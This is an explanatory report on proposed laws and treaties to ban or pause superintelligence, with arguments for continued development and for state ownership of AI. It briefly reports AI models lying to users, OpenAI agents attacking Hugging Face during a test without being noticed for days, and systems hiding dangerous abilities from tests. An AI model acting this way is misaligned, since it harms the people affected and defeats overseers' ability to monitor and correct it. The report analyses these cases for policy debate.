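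Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that, alongside the permanent ban, a temporary pause would cover "advanced" systems, defined as those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold, but to impose extra safety duties rather than a halt. The American pause would start at once, without waiting for China, and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

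That condition gives the executive branch a lot of control over the pause. A president could prolong it by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by appointing friendly officials and having them issue weak rules quickly. After the pause, development of systems above the threshold but short of superintelligence could resume under license. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that firms would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release.

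Some systems could be restricted whatever their size. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign for officials to watch. Whether such characteristics are banned or just monitored could decide what happens to products already on sale. Scher and colleagues note that current models sometimes lie to their users despite their developers' efforts, so a literal ban on deceptive systems might remove those models from the market. The sponsors' summary suggests that the department would instead supervise the removal of dangerous abilities.

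An individual who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution and the loss of its corporate charter. Attempts to evade the rules would also count as violations.

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. The sponsors wanted Democrats to make it a top priority if they won both houses, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, and Democrats did win both in November. But bills that have not passed expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Sanders and Casar will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs. Even if all 56 Democratic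 senators supported it, they would be four votes short of ending a filibuster. Democrats also fall short, in both houses, of the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto.

### The British bill

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. ControlAI had drafted it with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would prohibit developing, deploying and operating superintelligence. Its stated purpose is to "achieve and maintain" effective prevention within the United Kingdom, which implies an indefinite ban.

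Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes ControlAI's definition as covering a system that can seriously damage British security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Under this definition, which makes no comparison with human intelligence, a regulator would judge a system by what it could do, regardless of how much computation was used to train it. The bill would also let the authorities monitor and restrict precursors to such systems, create offences punishable by large fines or prison, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban.

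Sobel's bill will probably not become law. It is a private member's bill, and these rarely pass without government support. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers would not back the bill. They were still considering narrower measures against risks to national security.

### Whether the armed forces would have to obey

A treaty binds states, and a state is responsible for its army and intelligence services as well as its civil servants, so MIRI's limits would apply directly to a defence ministry. Much of the inspection regime exists because the drafters expect governments to suspect one another of running secret projects.

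*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a separate document on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, may leave room for projects that international officials approve. Under its Article II, governments would presume that a project was aimed at superintelligence if it broke the treaty's limits without explicit authorisation from the treaty's own agency. Governments would therefore have an interest in who the agency's officials were.

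It is harder to tell whether the American bill would bind the armed forces. According to the sponsors' summary, which neither names nor exempts them, "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence. American courts presume that "person" in a statute does not include the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise. The Supreme Court relied on that presumption in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019) to rule that a federal agency could not use a patent procedure open to any "person". But "entity" is a broader word, and the presumption has limits. In *Nardone v. United States* (1937), the Court decided that a wiretapping law addressed to "no person" applied to federal agents.

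The penalties suit companies better than government agencies, since a court can dissolve a corporation but not the Department of Defense. Sanders and Casar also compare their prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. That precedent is a problem for anyone who wants a full ban, because American law forbids private citizens to make nuclear weapons while the government keeps thousands of them. A bill that followed this model would let only the state use advanced AI. The bill could remove doubt about whom it binds by stating expressly that the ban covers federal agencies, including the military.

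British courts likewise presume that an Act does not bind the Crown, which includes ministries and the armed forces, unless it does so expressly or by necessary implication. The purpose clause in ControlAI's text refers to development within the United Kingdom without specifying whose, and those words alone would probably not bind the Ministry of Defence. British drafters often solve this with a short clause that binds the Crown but exempts it from criminal liability. A court can then declare a department's conduct unlawful.

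The campaigners' reasoning favours applying a ban to governments. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Sobel argued in PoliticsHome that no country could wield a superintelligence as a weapon. Des Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, concludes in a commentary for the defence institute RUSI that all governments should be able to accept a prohibition. If they are right, a military exemption would be pointless as well as dangerous. A defence ministry that expected to keep control of the system would still want an explicit exemption.

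| Text | What it forbids | Threshold | How long | Governments, armed forces and intelligence agencies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | Superintelligence, large new training runs and research leading towards it | Ban above 10²⁴ operations, approval from 10²², monitoring above 16 H100s | Until superintelligence is safe to build, perhaps decades | Bound, because states are the parties | Scher and colleagues |
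| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence, and for a time the development of advanced AI | Exceeding people in most domains or being able to disempower humanity; 10²⁵ operations for the pause | Permanent for superintelligence; until a new department is ready for the rest | Unsettled: "no person or entity", with no mention of the military in the summary | Sanders and Casar; Stan |
| British bill | Developing, deploying or operating superintelligence, with controls on precursors | Ability to cause serious damage to national security by defeating human authorities | Indefinite | Unsettled by the purpose clause; the Crown needs express words or necessary implication | ControlAI; Pinsent Masons |

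By these terms, the treaty comes closest to a full ban, but it still lets everyone keep using existing systems. The American and British bills would both be partial bans if courts read them as not applying to the state.

### A chatbot user, a university laboratory and a defence ministry

Suppose the 23-year-old office worker drafts letters with a chatbot trained using 9 × 10²⁵ operations. Under MIRI's treaty she could keep it, but its maker could train later models using at most 10²⁴ operations, about a ninetieth as many. The chatbot she kept would slowly go out of date.

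The American pause would also let her keep the chatbot, since it applies to development and Casar has said it would not cover all AI systems. The maker could start on a large successor once the department was ready and had granted a charter. Meanwhile, officials might require the maker to remove some abilities, such as hacking, from the current version. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so she would lose the chatbot altogether only if the department decided the chatbot already exceeded people in most domains. In Britain, she would probably notice no change unless the authorities restricted her chatbot as a precursor.

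The treaty would affect a university laboratory more. If the laboratory owned 32 H100 chips, it would have to move them to a monitored facility or give up half. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and the speed assumed above, a training run of 10²² operations costs about $14,000, so fairly ordinary academic experiments would require approval. The laboratory could train a small model to read heart scans, but it might not be allowed to study how to train language models more efficiently, however little the experiment cost.

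A run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $14 million at the same price, more than most laboratories could spend on one model, so the American pause would barely affect academic work. Its rules on precursors could still cover a project on self-modifying software. The British bill could also cover such a project, depending on which precursors the authorities chose to control.

The treaty would restrict a defence ministry more than either of the other two proposals. The ministry could use existing models to plan supplies or translate intercepted messages, but it could not train a new one above the limit, and it would have to let inspectors check what it ran on its larger computing clusters. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inspections could leak sensitive information.

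If the American bill did not bind the Pentagon, the Pentagon could train a system of any size with its own staff and chips while private developers waited. It would still have trouble replacing the companies that supply most of its advanced AI, unless their government contracts were exempt too. If the bill did bind it, the Pentagon would have to stop along with everyone else. The British ministry is in the same position under Sobel's bill, and no other user's rights depend so heavily on a single drafting choice.

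### Why superintelligence is hard to define in law

Whether a system exceeds human performance depends on which people it is compared with. Current chatbots probably know more chemistry, law and medieval history than the average adult, and by that standard some may already exceed human performance in most domains. They do worse when compared with the best specialist in each field. The result also depends on how officials count domains. If they divide mathematics into algebra, geometry and statistics, a system that is good at mathematics counts as good in three domains rather than one.

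Defining superintelligence by the harm it could do avoids this counting but makes it hard to prove that a system qualifies. The draft treaty on the book's website covers any AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test that ability directly, and MIRI itself argues that a sufficiently capable system would hide it. The presumption in Article II addresses this problem. An inspector would need to prove only that a project had exceeded the limits without permission, not that it could destroy humanity.

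ControlAI's definition has a different weakness, which is that it could arguably cover programs few people would call superintelligent. A specialised hacking program that could not write a letter or plan a holiday might still seriously damage British security by disabling police computers, and so arguably render "human authorities" ineffective. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, also backed by Sobel, uses a narrower definition, covering systems that can compromise national security autonomously, escape human oversight and upend international stability. The hacking program might do the first without the other two.

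Under AGORA's copy of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an earlier American bill, a system counts as superintelligence only if it has all of the listed characteristics or someone could easily modify it to have them. A developer could argue that its system fell outside the definition because it lacked one. Sanders and Casar join the two halves of their definition with "or", so a system that met either half would be illegal. Their wording covers more systems, both dangerous and harmless.

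Laws can use vague terms like "reasonable care" because courts settle the meaning case by case, after something has gone wrong. If MIRI is right, courts would not survive the first serious case of superintelligence, so they could not clarify a ban afterwards. A criminal law also has to give fair warning of what it forbids, and in the United States a court can strike down one that is too vague. A programmer facing 20 years in prison would have a strong argument that nobody could know in advance whether a system would exceed people "across most domains". *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review, finds that even common terms such as "frontier AI" lack clear boundaries, and that the choice of definition can affect whether a legal framework is enforceable.

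Compute thresholds give much better warning, but they measure how much computation a developer uses rather than how dangerous the model is, and a fixed threshold soon goes out of date. If engineers cut the operations needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations now would take 10²⁴ in about two years. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which transfers some of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computation. As regulators lowered the threshold to keep up, the ban would cover more universities and small firms.

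Casar's wish to stop AI from developing new AI raises a similar difficulty. Scher and colleagues point out that some large technology companies already claim AI writes a substantial fraction of their code. A law would have to distinguish between a programmer accepting a model's suggestions and a model designing its successor with only a programmer's formal approval.

The treaty and the American bill combine a broad prohibition with a numerical limit set well below it. The limit makes the law usable, but it also stops systems that would never have been dangerous. A large model trained only to predict how drugs affect the heart could exceed 10²⁴ operations as easily as a hacking agent, and heart patients would bear some of the harm from blocking it.

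## The case for letting development proceed

The most developed argument against a ban starts from the years of life that people would lose. For example, some patients would die sooner if a limit blocked a useful heart-drug model. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that everyone now alive will die without some great advance in medicine, and he thinks superintelligence could supply it. The economist Charles Jones asks how much danger faster growth is worth. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, and to remain under human control, so they see no emergency that calls for a ban. These arguments don't form a single case, because Bostrom's depends on AI far more powerful than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

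### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it, since about 170,000 people already die every day. He thinks superintelligence could speed up research enough to cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building it to a dangerous heart operation rather than to Russian roulette, because people who forgo it still face death from disease and ageing.

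He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, and leaves future generations for later work. In his simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never build it. Let L₀ be the years an average person has left without it, L₁ the years she would have after a successful launch, and x the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then gives her (1 − x) × L₁ years on average. That is more than L₀ when

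x < 1 − L₀ ÷ L₁

Bostrom sets L₀ at 40 years, roughly world life expectancy minus the age of the median person. For L₁, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Under the rule, launching then raises life expectancy as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 97%.

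The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. Bostrom also calculates the threshold for a success that adds only 20 years, and it drops to 33%. The break-even risks given earlier for the heart patient and the office worker follow from the same rule with even smaller benefits. Bostrom calls the 1,400-year figure conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, but it is conservative only if ageing can be stopped, which nobody has yet done in humans.

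### How long it is worth waiting

Bostrom's next model calculates how long to wait before launch, since few people think the only choices are now and never. The chance of catastrophe starts at some level and falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety research goes on, while one in 40 people dies each year. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than the chance of dying during that year, with a small adjustment for launches that would have failed anyway.

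There is a level of risk at which these two balance, and the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen that far. Bostrom's formulas put it at

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1 ÷ 40), m₁ the rate after a success (1 ÷ 1,400) and r the rate at which research shrinks the danger. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the balance falls at a 19% chance of catastrophe. Someone who thinks today's risk is 50% should wait a little over nine years. At 20% she should wait eight months, and below 19% not at all.

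Both very fast and very slow research can shorten the wait. If research halves the risk every year, the risk falls from 50% to about 3% in four years, and there is little reason to wait longer. If research removes only 1% of the risk each year, waiting achieves so little that launching is best once the risk is below 69%, so someone who starts at 50% should launch at once.

This argument still leaves room for long delays. In Bostrom's model, the best choice is a pause of about ten years if the risk is 50% and safety progress is 10% a year. A permanent ban is best only when the risk is extremely high and research can barely reduce it. MIRI's view of present methods is close to that, so it disagrees with Bostrom as much about whether alignment research can succeed as about the value of a longer life.

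Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in several ways. He applies a discount rate of 3%, so each year of life counts for 3% less than the year before it and the later centuries of a very long life count for almost nothing. He assumes that life after a success is twice as good as life now. He also makes each extra year worth less than the one before, since few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. The table applies his formulas to a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

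| Assumption added | Best wait | Chance of catastrophe at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy alone | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after success is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Extra years are worth less and less | 8.4 years | 21% |

The discount rate matters more to the choice between launching now and never launching, where it lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 44%. The prospect of better lives raises the acceptable risk, but only to a limit. With a 3% discount rate and 10% yearly progress, even an infinitely good future would not justify launching at a risk above 34%, because waiting would still make that future more likely.

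The medical assumption matters more than any of these changes. If success would raise life expectancy from 40 years to 60 instead of 1,400, the undiscounted model gives a launch level of 6%. Someone who starts at a 20% risk should then wait about 11 years rather than eight months. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about a ten-year pause because they expect different gains from medicine.

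The averages also combine people whose best launch dates differ widely. The heart patient, with 12 years left, does best if the launch comes when the risk is 44%, which means waiting about 15 months if the risk starts at 50%. The office worker, with 57 years left, does best with a 12-year wait. The real gap is probably wider, because the model keeps each person's chance of dying constant from year to year. A healthy 23-year-old is very unlikely to die in the next decade, so she loses little by waiting.

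### A late pause and the value of tests

In another model, Bostrom supposes that safety research would go fastest just after developers had a system capable of becoming superintelligent but before they put it to wide use, because they could study the actual system and use it to help with the research. The easiest gains would be gone after a few months. In many of his scenarios, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach that stage quickly and then pause for some months or a few years.

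He also considers developers who don't know how dangerous their system is. They treat seven possible levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely, then run tests that the system fails with a probability equal to its risk. If the system passes the first test, their average estimate of the risk falls from 50% to about 20%. If it fails, the estimate rises to about 80%. Developers should therefore base the launch on the results rather than fix a date in advance.

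MIRI would reject the assumption behind those numbers, since it expects the most dangerous systems to pass. A late pause also requires someone to hold a dangerous system safely while studying it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a system can do harm even when it is kept from the public.

Medical progress without superintelligence would also change the timing. Bostrom gives the example of treatments that slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. A 50-year delay would then carry a lower risk of death than ten years at today's rates. Aguirre hopes that specialised tools can produce this sort of progress. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such a fall in mortality is, so his models can't show that Aguirre's route to better medicine would fail.

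### Giving priority to the worse off

Prioritarianism gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that it favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick cannot wait for safer methods and the poor and miserable have less to lose. He finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger. The farmer's interests, which would favour moving sooner, would therefore count for more than the office worker's.

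The heart patient's claim to extra weight is more disputed. One could say that at 75 she has already had a full life, while the office worker stands to lose hers. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view, on which life beyond about 70 years adds little. On this view the best wait would be considerably longer, because centuries of extra life would lose most of their value and the loss from a failed launch would fall mainly on the young.

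He rejects the view, partly based on a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but it doesn't show that 1,400 years are worth close to 35 times as much as 40.

### The objection that the rule accepts mass death

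Suppose 100 people have 40 years left each, or 4,000 years in total. If 97 of them are killed and the other three get 1,400 years each, the total rises to 4,200. By the simple rule, this is an improvement. The rule gives the same answer whether 97% of humanity is certain to die or there is a 97% chance that everyone dies, and Bostrom allows in a footnote that the risk can mean the expected share of people killed. Critics add that the certain killing would leave survivors to carry on the human race, so the gamble is even worse for anyone who cares even slightly about the future.

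Bostrom has replied that the simple rule shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that it doesn't make a 97% risk acceptable. He also suggests that allowing a technology to develop may be morally different from a lottery in which somebody kills people, and that a lottery would leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives. The paper states that its analysis implies no particular policy by itself. This is a fair answer to the charge about 97%. But in the case tabulated above, launching is still optimal under his more careful models at a 15–25% chance of catastrophe, which by the same reasoning is equivalent to killing between one person in seven and one in four.

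In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom calls Bostrom's disclaimer that the paper considers only people now alive a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion that readers are likely to draw anyway. He fears that politicians and company heads will use the paper as a guide. Even if he is right about the effects of publishing the paper, that would not make its calculations wrong.

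His more fundamental objection is about what people want. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He offers no survey for this, but the point doesn't depend on the exact number. The models include only people's desire for long and pleasant lives for themselves, but people also want their grandchildren to live and humanity to continue. Bostrom argues that love for relatives may roughly cancel out, since the young also want their parents to survive, but that can be true only of relatives who are already alive.

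Even a modest concern for future generations could justify a longer wait. Bostrom's first timing model gives a wait of nine years when the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. If people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they could extend the wait to almost 20 years, which would lower the chance of extinction at launch from 19% to 6%.

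Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched a superintelligence. Bostrom can answer that he was working out what would benefit people, which is a separate question from who has the right to decide. Similarly, a surgeon may be right that an operation would help and still need the patient's permission.

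### Whether longer lives would reach everyone

Bostrom assumes in his models that every survivor gets the same longer life. He notes that citizens of the leading country and people involved in a launch might gain more, but leaves that outside the scope of his paper. The assumption of equal benefits may be the most important one for ordinary people, since life-extending treatments might be expensive, or their owners might ration them.

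The simple rule can account for a person's chance of getting the treatments. Suppose the farmer has 40 years left and a one in 100 chance of receiving them if the launch succeeds. Her remaining life expectancy after a success is then 0.01 × 1,400 + 0.99 × 40, or about 54 years, and her break-even risk is 25%. If her chance of treatment is one in ten, her break-even risk rises to 77%. If she has no chance, her break-even risk is zero, and she should refuse any risk.

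These figures help Bostrom more than one might expect, because even a small chance of a 1,400-year life is worth a great deal by his measure. But the result depends heavily on that speculative lifespan. If the treatments added only 20 years, a one in 100 chance would be worth about ten weeks of life on average, and the farmer's break-even risk would fall to about 0.5%.

The rule also leaves out outcomes worse than death. Some critics worry that whoever controlled a successful superintelligence might use it to dominate everyone else, perhaps permanently. Someone who expects that can't treat every success as a gain, no matter how long people lived afterwards.

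### Jones's model of growth and risk

Besides better medicine, advanced AI could bring higher incomes, a benefit Jones studied in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). According to Bostrom's summary, a planner in Jones's model tries to maximize overall welfare by choosing how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. The best choice depends strongly on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

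A simple version shows why. Let g be the yearly growth that AI brings and δ the yearly chance of extinction. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of spending. If v is six, people value a year of life at six times what they spend in a year. Another year of AI raises spending by g but puts everything at risk with probability δ, so it is worthwhile only while

g > δ × v

Growth raises v because, as people get richer, another pair of shoes matters less to them and staying alive to enjoy what they have matters more. Suppose AI brings 10% annual growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction, and v starts at six. The planner should then stop once v reaches ten. The table shows how long that takes under three assumptions about the value of extra income.

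| Value of each doubling of income | Years of running AI | Rise in income | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the doubling before | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| Half the doubling before | 4.5 | 57% | 4.4% |
| A quarter of the doubling before | 2.4 | 27% | 2.4% |

In the first row, people accept a one in three chance of extinction for enormous wealth. In the other two, they stop the AI within five years. All three rows start from the same growth, danger and value of life, so the difference comes only from how much people care about becoming richer. If the yearly risk were 2%, the stopping point would be five, below the starting value of six, so the planner should never start the AI.

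Poorer people should accept more risk for growth, because extra income is worth more to them. In the second row, someone with a third of the average income would run the AI for about 15 years and accept a total risk of 14%. That supports the farmer's claim to faster development, provided her income grows as fast as everyone else's. If the owners of AI took most of the gain and the office worker's income rose by only 2% a year, she would face the full 1% annual risk for a fifth of the growth, so she should refuse to run the AI at all.

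Bostrom reports that the tolerable risk in Jones's model is much higher if AI also lowers death rates. A rich person gains little from more money, but more years of a comfortable life are still valuable. So for people who place little value on extra income, economic growth is a weak reason to accept a risk of extinction, and the case for proceeding depends again on medical progress.

Growth could also make people safer. Bostrom cites a 2020 paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which a society is most at risk when it is advanced enough to build dangerous technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth might shorten that period. The argument works only if the extra wealth arrives before the technology becomes uncontrollable, and if people spend it on safety.

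### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with both Bostrom and MIRI about how AI will develop. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will be a powerful tool comparable to electricity or the internet. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They expect the large economic effects to take decades, which would leave institutions time to adapt.

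*AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation by Narayanan published by the World Bank, separates stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces a new method, and innovation turns it into a product. People and firms then adopt the product, and it diffuses through society as they change how they work. In programming, for example, language models were the invention, an AI code editor is the product, and the early adopters are individuals who use it to make simple apps. Rapid progress in invention does not necessarily speed up the later stages.

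Electricity followed this pattern. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station opened, factory productivity rose little. Large gains came only when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines, retrained workers and reorganised the work.

Safety concerns further slow the use of AI where mistakes can cause serious harm. The health software company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. It had learned to predict sepsis partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect an infection. Hospitals have good reason to test such systems slowly. Drugs also have to be tested on patients, however much computing power is available.

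This reasoning fits some of what has happened since. AI has advanced quickly in mathematics, where a researcher can check a proof without waiting for a clinical trial, and much less visibly in treating disease. The same reasoning also weakens Bostrom's case. If trials and hospital routines determine how quickly treatments arrive, delaying the strongest models by ten years may make very little difference to the heart patient, because most of the new treatments would have arrived after her death anyway. Bostrom's case needs an AI that can overcome these limits, and such a system would be much closer to the one MIRI fears.

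Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in charge of AI, and think that a growing share of human jobs will consist of supervising it. They don't think keeping control needs a scientific breakthrough. The July attack on Hugging Face is a problem for their view, since OpenAI failed for days to notice what its agents had done. They could fairly answer that better isolation and monitoring, which are ordinary engineering, would have stopped it. MIRI replies that such measures work only while the agents are less capable than the engineers.

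### Resilience instead of prohibition

Narayanan and Kapoor support rules for high-stakes uses of AI, and point to the curbs on automated trading that followed the American stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. But they would deal with catastrophic risks mainly through resilience, which means preparing society to prevent, absorb and recover from harm even when dangerous AI is available. For example, software companies could repair security flaws faster, laboratories could screen orders for dangerous DNA, and hospitals could keep backups that work without a network.

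A ban relies on nonproliferation, which means keeping a technology out of people's hands. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that nonproliferation is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. If one developer breaks a ban and publishes a model's weights, the ban has failed for that model everywhere, but a hospital with good backups is still protected against hackers, whichever model they use. The institute warns that governments that neglect resilience may later need harsher, less effective measures.

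This approach restricts ordinary people's liberty very little and is useful even if superintelligence never arrives. It also protects them from human misuse of AI, which worried more respondents to the Quinnipiac poll than autonomous agents did. But resilience assumes that enough of society survives an attack to repair the damage. If MIRI is right about a system that can defeat humanity, society could not recover, so the attack would have to be prevented. A government can also combine resilience with a ban, by prohibiting the most dangerous systems and still paying for hospital backups.

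Much therefore depends on whether AI will stay normal. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI would spread slowly, that there are strict limits on the speed of progress, and that people can stay safe by controlling AI without also aligning it. AI companies are an important test because they are the first users of their own models and can use them for further AI research without persuading a hospital or a factory to change anything. Slow adoption elsewhere is weak evidence of how fast that research could progress.

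Either too much or too little caution about AI would do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Bostrom similarly warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. But a society that prepared only for a normal technology might find out too late that AI wasn't one.

### What has reached ordinary people so far

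The clearest gain for ordinary users is lower prices. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price developers paid to use models about as capable as GPT-3.5, the system behind the original ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million text fragments in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. This helps clinics and small businesses that could not have paid the earlier rate. However, the drop applies to a fixed level of ability, and the newest models can remain expensive.

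Many people also use AI, though that doesn't mean they depend on it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, which produces text or images. Most of them used it rarely, so it took up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by less than one percentage point. Personal computers had reached only 20% of adults after three years, but buying one was a much larger commitment than opening a website. The AI figures date from before AI agents became common, so they are better evidence of early adoption than of current use.

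Some patients have already benefited from AI. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary breast cancer screening or to screening in which AI helped doctors read the X-rays. Screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and reduced the doctors' reading workload by 44%. The system was a specialised tool of the kind Aguirre wants to keep, so its success doesn't support building general AI.

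A study in Kenya is closer to the farmer's situation. Penda Health, which runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI to test an assistant that checked clinicians' decisions and flagged possible mistakes. Over nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians who had the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study did not establish that their patients recovered better, and OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result. Still, the study suggests that a general model can help where doctors are scarce.

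The assistant ran on a model that OpenAI had released in 2024. Clinics could keep using such a model under MIRI's treaty and during the American pause, so the medical gains patients already have are mainly a reason not to ban existing systems. To justify building stronger ones, supporters need evidence that the heart patient or the farmer would gain something that present models and specialised tools can't provide, and so far that evidence is mostly forecasts.

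## The case for reserving advanced AI to the state

A person can expect stronger models to bring large benefits and still not want private companies to own them. Socialists, defence hawks and the chief executive of OpenAI have all suggested that the state should own or run advanced AI. Commentators tend to call all these plans nationalisation, but they cover at least four arrangements that would affect ordinary people very differently.

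| Arrangement | Who decides | Who may use the system | How the public is meant to benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalised companies | The government, as owner | Whoever the government admits, possibly everyone | A share of the profits, and products chosen for their social value |
| Secret national-security project | The president, with defence and intelligence officials | Cleared staff and the armed forces | Protection from foreign powers and accidents |
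| International public laboratory | Member states, by treaty | The laboratory's staff, and whoever the members admit | Shared discoveries and an end to racing between members |
| Public option | A public agency, for its own model only | Everyone, alongside private models | A cheaper or more trustworthy alternative |

State ownership alone doesn't determine who can use advanced AI. A nationalised company could keep selling its chatbot to everyone, as a state railway sells tickets, or it could close the service and work only for the government. A secret project limits use to the state by design. An international laboratory limits use to the governments that share the technology if its treaty forbids everyone else to build comparable systems. A public option doesn't limit use to the state, because people can still buy private models.

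### Taking over the companies

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to seize AI companies. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction that a few very rich owners should not hold. Ackerman attacks a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, under which regulators would block a model that threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. He calls this permission to harm up to 50 people. That is unfair, since a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms legal. But he is right that Anthropic is helping to choose when the public may interfere with it.

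In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he writes that the owners should get nothing. He would use the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president put military orders ahead of other customers'. *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, an earlier article on his site, Forever Wars, concedes that the act may not allow outright nationalisation. The Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills in 1952, and a year later Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse. As a fallback, the article proposes waiting until the companies need a bailout and then imposing contract prices just short of confiscation. The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for property it takes for public use, so a seizure without payment would probably fail in court.

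Sanders has proposed a smaller transfer, in a separate bill from his ban on superintelligence. Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, explains that the bill would claim 50% of every "systemically important" company, from AI developers to chipmakers, and aim to pay every American an annual sum. The farmer would get nothing, because she is not American. If those companies paid out $340 billion a year in dividends, the public's half would come to $500 for each of 340 million Americans. That would help the heart patient with her bills but would not replace the office worker's salary. To give each American $50,000 a year, the companies would have to pay out $34 trillion, roughly what the whole American economy now produces annually.

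In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders asks for control as well as money. If votes were proportional to shares, owning half would let the government block decisions but not impose its own. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions proposals that separate money from control. Non-voting shares would pay citizens without giving them a say, while "golden shares" would let a government veto decisions that threaten public safety.

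A public owner might build different products. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) suggests that nationalised laboratories could refuse advertising, train only on properly licensed data and give up the pursuit of AGI. They could also stop duplicating one another's enormous training runs. This kind of nationalisation would slow frontier development, whereas most defence hawks want nationalisation to speed it up.

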